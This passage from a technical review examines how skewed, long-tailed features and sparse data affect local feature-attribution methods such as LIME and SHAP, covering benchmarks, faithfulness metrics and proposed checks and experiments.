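3. Group rows with similar gains into clusters.
4. Assign a new case to the nearest cluster in the original feature space.
5. Report the cluster's average gain from each feature as that feature's attribution.

The method replaces an unstable individual estimate with a group average, which is covered by established statistical theory. Amoukou and Brunel claim that this makes attributions more accurate and stable than those of LIME and Shapley values while keeping detail that global methods lose. *GRANITE*, a related framework, also divides the feature space into regions, but chooses them so that different explanation methods agree within each one.

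Regions suit skewed features because their widths can vary. But a region in the tail may contain few people, in which case the result depends on the rows used to measure the gain. For example, six of the ten people above 10.2 defaulted by chance, although the true rate is 30%. A model with income predicts 60% for them, and one without income predicts about 30%. On these ten people, income reduces the squared error by 43% of the outcome's variance, so it looks very important. On new people, who default at the true rate, income increases the error by the same amount.

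New outcomes could therefore reveal the sample artefact, which neither LIME nor SHAP can do from the model alone. But with only ten new people, the standard error is about 41 percentage points, almost as large as the effect.

### Fewer unrealistic rows, more variance

All these methods replace extrapolation with reliance on a small number of neighbours. Zhao and colleagues express this trade-off for conditional Shapley values by splitting the error of an estimate into two parts:

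total error = (estimate from N rows − estimate from unlimited rows) + (estimate from unlimited rows − true value)

The first part, called observation bias, comes from having too little data and can make a useless feature look important. The second, called structural bias, comes from wrong assumptions, and more data does not remove it. Assuming that features are independent reduces observation bias but can increase structural bias.

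Zhao and colleagues illustrate observation bias with a model that outputs 10x₂ and ignores x₁. The two features are independent and have averages of 0. In a sample of 100 rows, one row has an unusual x₁ of 5 and an x₂ of 1. The empirical method estimates the average output given x₁ = 5 from that row alone and gets 10, when the correct answer is 0. It therefore attributes about 5, half of the prediction, to x₁ instead of 0.

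The same calculation for the person who earns 10.2 shows both kinds of error. Suppose a model ignores income and its score is the logarithm of a person's credit limit, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This person's true conditional attribution for income is 0 if income and credit limits are unrelated in the population, and 1.05 if their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9.

| People counted as her neighbours | Number in 1,000 | Typical random error if unrelated (true value 0) | Average estimate if related (true value 1.05) |
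|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes from 9.2 to 11.2 | 5 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| Incomes above 10.2 | 10 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Incomes above 3.6 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With five neighbours, the estimate is nearly unbiased, but an irrelevant income typically gets an attribution of about 0.2 in either direction. Using all ten people above her reduces the random error only slightly and biases the estimate, because they earn more than she does. With a hundred neighbours, the random error is small, but the estimate is a quarter too low when the features are related. The last row gives the interventional Shapley value, which has no random error here and is 0 in both populations.

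The choice is much easier for an applicant with the median income, because about 80 people earn within 10% of the median. A narrow neighbourhood there has little bias and a random error of only about 0.06. The trade-off between bias and random error is severe mainly in the tail, where an analyst most wants to avoid extrapolation.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They added a feature of pure noise to the bicycle and census data. Its values came from one normal distribution in 99.9% of cases and from another in the remaining 0.1%, or about 15 training rows in the bicycle data and 33 in the census data. They then estimated conditional Shapley values with a network trained to predict the model's output from any subset of the features. For cases with the rare values, the noise feature got a high attribution in both datasets, even though the network was trained on the whole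 training set. The experiment tests a thinly populated range under controlled conditions, but the rare values came from a second normal distribution, not a long tail.

In the same study, the error from limited data fell as rows were added. It levelled off quickly for interventional values, but the conditional estimates remained more sensitive to sample size, especially on the census data. Both datasets have fewer than 20 features, and the team expects the problem to be worse with more features.

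### Does the explanation still describe the model?

Conditional Shapley values gave income an attribution of 1.05 in a model that never used it. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the explanation. The attribution is informative to someone who knows only a person's income, because a high income suggests a high credit limit and therefore a high score. But changing the income alone would not change the score.

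Zhao and colleagues want attributions that are true to the data in this sense. Their example is two linear models, 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂, in a population where x₁ is always twice x₂. The models make identical predictions, but interventional Shapley values credit mainly x₁ in the first and mainly x₂ in the second. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure because the two features carry the same information. But the difference matters to an engineer who needs to know what happens if one of the two columns breaks.

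Of these methods, DFAX depends least on the model. If two models make the same predictions on the available rows, they get the same DFAX scores, even if their predictions differ elsewhere. Suppose the lender's decision depends only on income, and an applicant earns 10.2 and has a credit limit of 8. With a narrow kernel, her income gets a score of about 0.005 and her credit limit gets 0.011, so the feature that the lender ignores ranks first. Li and Ting note that the method can also use true outcomes instead of predictions, in which case it explains the classes in the data without any model. R-LOCO has a similar limitation because it retrains the model to measure how useful a feature is for predicting outcomes.

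Li and Ting reply that most users want to understand a model on the kind of data it will handle, and that its response to impossible rows is irrelevant. This is persuasive for ordinary applicants but less so for a feature with a long tail, such as income, because some new applicants will have higher incomes than anyone in the data. The only way to learn how the model will treat them is to query it at those incomes.

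Neighbourhood SHAP stays closer to the model because it changes only the comparison group. If a feature has no effect on the model's output and is independent of the other features, its attribution is 0 apart from sampling error. If it is related to other features, its attribution may not be 0, because the weights depend on which features are absent. For example, even if the model doesn't use income, switching income from absent to present can change the average credit limit in the comparison group.

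None of the methods shows whether the model learned a real pattern. In the example with six chance defaults, a conditional Shapley value for the applicant who earns 12 would use only realistic rows but still attribute about 30 points of risk to an accident of the sample.

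## Measuring and checking explanations under skew

Researchers have scored explainers on real data with general-purpose metrics, and on simulated data for which they know the correct explanation. Skew can distort the metrics, and simulated features often have little or no skew.

### A benchmark on 32 datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and reports how much the prediction changes. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model. Where possible, they explained five rows per class that all three models had classified correctly and five that all three had got wrong. Each explanation received five scores:

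- Faithfulness measures whether altering the features with large attributions changes the prediction most. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- Selectivity is a deletion score like the one in the previous section, but with a baseline value instead of random replacements. Lower is better.
- Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation across 20 slightly altered copies of the row, and maximum sensitivity is the largest such change. Lower is better for both.
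- Complexity measures how evenly the attributions φ spread over the features. It is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is feature j's share of the total absolute attribution.

The researchers grouped the results by the models' predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages for rows that all three models got right.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Selectivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
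| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation's lead in faithfulness means little, because the explainer and the metric do almost the same thing, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. The three explainers have almost the same selectivity scores. LIME scores well on stability but poorly on faithfulness, possibly because of its settings. The benchmark used a kernel width of 0.1 and only 200 perturbed points, and in the income example a narrow kernel let LIME's penalty shrink the attributions almost to zero. Attributions that small don't change much, so they would score as stable.

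KernelSHAP's high sensitivity is also hard to interpret because its attributions vary from run to run. Without reruns on unaltered rows, the benchmark can't separate this noise from a real response to the altered values.

The paper concludes that dataset complexity and feature distributions seem to be the main factors behind the quality of explanations. The results support the role of dataset complexity better than that of feature distributions. Predictive performance was only weakly related to the scores, so other causes are possible. The only dataset property the researchers correlated with the scores was the number of features, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the complexity metric and weaker correlations with the other metrics.

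Even the 0.71 is partly a result of how complexity is defined, because the highest possible complexity is the logarithm of the number of features. A dataset with 4 features can't score above 1.4, while the one with 1,776 features can reach 7.5. The researchers did not measure skewness or any other aspect of the feature distributions, so that part of the conclusion is an inference.

The benchmark also contains few extreme cases. With two classes, each dataset contributes about 20 rows, and a random sample of 20 rows has only an 18% chance of including one from the top 1% of a given feature.

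### How skew distorts the scores

Many faithfulness metrics replace important features and measure the change in the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those. Both need a replacement value, and researchers often use the mean.

In the income example, the mean is at the 69th percentile, so "removing" someone's income by replacing it with the mean gives her a higher income than most people have. Suppose a lender adds credit rating to the score from the first section. An applicant earns 10 times the median income, and her rating adds 0.30 to her score compared with an average rating. Ratings are distributed symmetrically, so their mean and median are equal.

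| Replacement for her income | Drop from replacing income | Drop from replacing rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Random people's incomes, averaged | 0.44 | 0.30 |

An explanation that ranks income first fails the test when the replacement is the mean, but passes with either of the other replacements. The test therefore favours explainers that use the same baseline as it does. Averaging over random people avoids the problem with the mean, but it favours SHAP, which uses the same kind of comparison.

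Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* that a feature whose value is close to the mean gets an importance score of about zero, because replacing it with the mean barely changes the model's output. If the mean income is 1.65 times the median, a mean-replacement test would give income a score of about zero for someone who earns that much, however steeply the model's output rises with income at that point.

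Another test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. For example, an exact Shapley explanation of the six chance defaults above an income of 10.2 would get a perfect score.

Sensitivity metrics have a different problem, because they alter every row by a similar amount, which spans many people near the median income and few in the tail. Pereira and colleagues used perturbations between 0.01 and 0.05 on normalised features. If "normalised" means measured in standard deviations, the largest of these moves an income by 0.11. In a sample of 1,000, about 86 people earn within that distance of the median, but on average fewer than one earns within that distance of 10.2. If it means rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same perturbation moves an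 income by 1.25, and 791 people earn within that distance of the median, compared with about 7 for 10.2.

An explanation in the tail can look perfectly stable under small perturbations, because the measured sensitivity depends on where the row lies relative to the model's thresholds. With the tree that predicts a 60% risk for incomes above 10.2 and 30% for incomes below it, moving an applicant's income from 12 to 12.1 changes neither her prediction nor her Shapley value. Her sensitivity is therefore zero, even though only ten people determined the prediction. For an applicant with an income of 10.2, the smallest step across the threshold changes the attribution by 30 percentage points.

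A researcher could instead choose perturbations that cover the same share of people around each person. A range containing 1% of the population runs from 0.99 to 1.01 around the median, but from 8.8 to 13.1 around the 99th percentile. Perturbations for the applicant who earns 12 would then reach the step at 10.2. But a correct explanation would also score lower if the true risk changed over such a wide range, so it makes sense to report both versions.

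Neither version can detect that the model would have been different with other training data, because both keep the model fixed.

### Tests with a known answer

Simulated data avoid some of these problems. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that some metrics need the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Researchers can only approximate this distribution with real data, and the paper warns that the approximation may be very poor where density is low. With simulated data, they can calculate it exactly.

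Simulations often leave out long tails. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) spread every feature evenly between −1 and 1, and Koenen and Wright used normal distributions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which trains a network on simulated tables to estimate feature importance, reports an average absolute skewness of 0.91 in 500 simulated datasets and 2.35 in the 11 real datasets used for evaluation. The medians were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.98, so a few very skewed datasets account for much of the difference in averages. The paper names the missing heavy tails as one reason the network performed less consistently on real data.

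#### Noise and correlation

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested six explainers on tree-based models. They generated 24 datasets with two normally distributed features, combining two rules for the outcome, three levels of label noise and four levels of correlation. The outcome depends equally on both features under the first rule and on only one under the second.

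LIME and another surrogate method gave too much importance to the unneeded feature. Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the average outcome along a path through the tree, was the most sensitive to noise. KernelSHAP and two other versions of SHAP gave similar results, but none of the six explainers matched the intended importances on average. All the features were normally distributed, so these results show effects of noise and correlation but don't test the effect of skew.

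The right answer also needs to be defined carefully. Under the second rule, Ayad and colleagues set the unneeded feature's true importance equal to its correlation with the other feature. With a correlation of 0.9 and no label noise, the true importance is 0.9. The decision tree they trained gave the feature an importance of 0, so an explanation that described the tree correctly would count as wrong.

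Another of their trees is a clear example of a sample artefact. With half of the labels flipped at random, neither feature contains any information about the outcome. Yet at a correlation of 0.1, the tree for the second rule gave all its importance to the feature that the rule doesn't use. Its accuracy was 58%, close to chance. A model can therefore fit chance patterns even without skew, and a benchmark that compares explanations with the intended rule would wrongly attribute the resulting mismatch to the explainer.

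#### The effect of preprocessing

Rahnama and colleagues computed the correct explanations from the model itself. In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its value, and they compared the ranking of these contributions with the rankings from LIME and SHAP. Over 20 regression datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.89 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. For logistic regressions on 20 classification datasets, the averages were only 0.26 and 0.21, respectively, even though LIME and SHAP were used to explain the log odds, which are linear in the features.

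They also tried three ways of scaling the inputs. The choice of scaling barely affected the models' accuracy, but it did change the agreement. The third column below shows the result of applying their definition to the median earner in the income example, using a model whose output rises by β for every increase in income equal to the median.

| Scaling | What zero means | "True" contribution at the median | LIME | SHAP |
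|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mean | −0.65β | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Min-max | Lowest value | +0.96β | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Robust | Median | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

All three scalings are linear, so they leave skewness unchanged. They move the zero point, which changes the supposedly true contribution, but the Shapley value at the median stays at −0.65β if the reference data represent the whole population. For a symmetric feature, standard and robust scaling would share a zero point, so skew could account for part of the difference between those two rows. The study did not test this, and changing the scale also changes how regularisation affects a model.

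The zero point may also explain much of the low agreement for classification. LIME's average correlation with the logistic regression's contributions was about 0.7 or higher on all six datasets without categorical features, and below 0.5 on the other 14. When a category's yes-or-no column is 0, its contribution is exactly 0 under this definition, but its Shapley value can be nonzero because not belonging to the category can also affect the prediction.

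Explainers that were more accurate by this definition did not necessarily do better in deletion tests. For logistic regression, LIME agreed best with the model's contributions on average, but a third method, local permutation importance, did best when the researchers replaced the top features. Choosing an explainer by its deletion score can therefore lead to one that agrees less with the model's contributions.

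#### Thin regions and long tails

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) examine the effect of low density more directly in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*. They simulated 1,000 rows with two independent, normally distributed features, only one of which determined the outcome. A logistic regression learned this almost perfectly, with coefficients of 11.98 and 0.04. The SHAP values should have been symmetric, and they were, except in regions with few data points.

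This suggests that low density can disturb explanations even when the features are symmetric and the model is simple. But the evidence is a single contour plot, without repeated samples or a measure of effect size. Contours in sparse regions depend on few points, so the asymmetry could come partly from the plot.

The next experiment by Barr and colleagues is a better guide to designing a test. Adding correlation between the features appeared to shrink the SHAP values. When they kept the model trained on correlated data but went back to the uncorrelated reference data, the values were essentially the same as before, so the change had come from the reference data and not from anything the model had learned.

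Three studies of conditional Shapley values drew features from the Burr distribution, which is positive, skewed and heavy-tailed. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) and *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) chose it because it is one of the few such distributions whose conditional distributions have a known formula.

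The third, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), varied the weight of the tails over six settings. The method that assumed the correct distribution was the most accurate, and those that assumed a normal distribution or a normal copula did relatively poorly. But as the tails became lighter, the average correlation between features also fell, from 0.80 to 0.25, so the two effects can't be separated. The simulation with adjustable skewness in the previous section had the same flaw. None of these studies varies the skewness of one feature while keeping everything else, including the true function, fixed.

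### Checking one attribution

Someone who has to judge a single explanation can learn more from a few direct checks than from benchmark scores. The order matters little, but each check should change only one thing:

1. Count the training rows near the case, both on the feature in question and on the other important features. For a tree, count the rows in the leaf.
2. Rerun the explainer about 20 times with new random seeds, using the same model and reference data. This gives the noise floor that Patel used to judge the effect of binning.
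3. Draw 20 new sets of reference rows of the same size, keeping the model and the seed. For LIME, change the kernel width instead.
4. Refit the model on about 200 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the training rows and equal to them in number. Explain the same case each time with the original reference rows and seed. Any caps, bins or transformations estimated from the data belong inside the refit.

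| Result | Likely source | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Few rows nearby | Too little data for the model | Whether the model got the tail wrong; a linear model also uses distant rows |
| Large changes with new seeds | Explainer | Whether a stable answer is correct |
| Large changes with new reference rows | Choice of comparison group | Which comparison group suits the question |
| Large changes after refitting | Model | Whether the pattern would recur with new people |

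The second check is particularly easy to overinterpret. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME on data simulated from a decision tree, using one case from each of six leaves. LIME found the three features that mattered throughout the tree, but its explanations did not reliably show the structure around each case. The paper recommends choosing the sampling range deliberately, since it determines whether LIME picks up local or global structure.

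The default version of LIME, which gave the applicant who earns 12 an income attribution of only about +1 point, would pass the second check because, with 5,000 perturbed points, random draws would typically move that attribution by less than half a point. But feeding the tree a series of incomes, as in the first section, would reveal the step at 10.2.

A good fit between the surrogate and the model does not show that the attributions are stable. Patel found that the fit of LIME's surrogates stayed almost constant across conditions in which the attributions changed.

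### A worked case from the tail

Suppose the same applicant has a predicted risk of 60%, and SHAP gives her income an attribution of about +30 points. The tree has a few other features, so the explainer has to sample. The results below are invented, but the row count and the ranges for the last two checks are what the income example would typically produce.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Training rows with incomes above 10.2 | 10 of 1,000, including 6 defaults |
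| 20 new seeds | +29.5 to +29.9 points |
| 20 new sets of 100 reference rows | +29.1 to +30.0 points |
| 200 bootstrap refits, middle 95% | −3 to +60 points |
| Refits with an attribution of zero or less | 4% |

Changing the seeds or reference rows hardly affects the explanation, so the uncertainty does not come from the explainer. Refitting the model produces a wide range of results, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from the model, and the row count explains why.

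The attribution of +30 points is correct for this model, but the true risk is the same at every income, so an attribution computed from it would be 0.

The bootstrap makes the evidence for an income effect look stronger than it is. Income raises her risk in 96% of the refits, but every refit draws on the same ten people, six of whom defaulted, so the results centre on a 60% risk instead of the true 30%. The calculation also does not account for the tree having picked this split because the outcomes above it were unusual. An apparent effect can therefore be an accident even when the bootstrap range is narrow, though a wide range is still a reliable warning.

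The bank can distinguish a 60% risk from a 30% risk only by observing new outcomes. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference, it needs about 17 new borrowers with incomes above 10.2. Finding that many would take about 1,700 new borrowers. Until then, it could merge the tail leaf with the one below it, the minimum-leaf-size remedy from the section on training.

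### An experiment that would isolate skew

A controlled test would have to change the shape of one feature's distribution and nothing else. This is difficult because keeping "the same function" can mean two things. If risk depends on the amount of income, lengthening the tail moves people to different parts of the risk curve and changes their outcomes. If risk depends on income rank, everyone keeps their outcome, but the curve of risk against the amount of income changes shape.

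The simplest starting point is a feature with no effect. Its true function is flat whether the feature is measured in money or in ranks, and its correct interventional Shapley value is 0 for everyone.

The researcher could simulate 1,000 people with a 30% risk of default and give each a random rank. The feature's values would then come from a normal distribution, which has a skewness of 0, or from log-normal distributions with log standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which have skewnesses of 0.8, 1.8, 3.3 and 6.2. Rescaling each version to the same mean and standard deviation removes differences in scale. The ranks, outcomes, other features, sample size and tuning procedure would stay the same in all five versions. Barr and colleagues built their generator around copulas, which could also keep the dependence between features fixed in a later round.

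Skewness can't be varied entirely independently of kurtosis, the fourth standardised moment, which is always at least 1 plus the square of the skewness. A skewness of 6.2 therefore requires a kurtosis of at least 39, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so the experiment needs a symmetric control with equally heavy tails. Giving each person's distance from the mean a random sign produces a control with the same variance and kurtosis but a skewness of 0. If explanations are just as poor for this control at points of equal density, the problem is thin data rather than asymmetry.

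For each version, the researcher would train a linear model, a boosted tree model and a neural network on 200 simulated samples. That number is enough to estimate the spread of the attributions to within about 5%. The main measure would be the error at the median, the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and the top of the sample, split into two parts:

error = (explainer's estimate − exact attribution for the trained model) + (exact attribution for the trained model − attribution for the true function)

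The first part comes from the explainer and the second from the model. Running the explainer on the true function instead of a trained model is another way to examine the first part. Swapping the reference data between versions, as Barr and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the comparison group. LIME needs its own target, such as the true slope around the case, because it doesn't estimate a Shapley value.

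A second stage would replace the flat function with one like the lender's score, tested in two versions, one held fixed as a function of money amounts and the other as a function of ranks. The simulation with Burr features and variational autoencoders already includes a rank-based step, which converts each feature to a uniform scale while keeping the dependence between features.

Some of the simulation's results can be predicted. For a linear model with the flat function, the leverage formula implies that the top earner's attribution would typically differ from zero by about 5 percentage points when the feature is normal and by about 16 points when its skewness is 6.2. For a tree, the Shapley value at a given rank in the training sample should not change. A simulation that failed to reproduce both results would have an error in its setup. No such formula exists for neural networks, so the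 experiment would be most informative for them.
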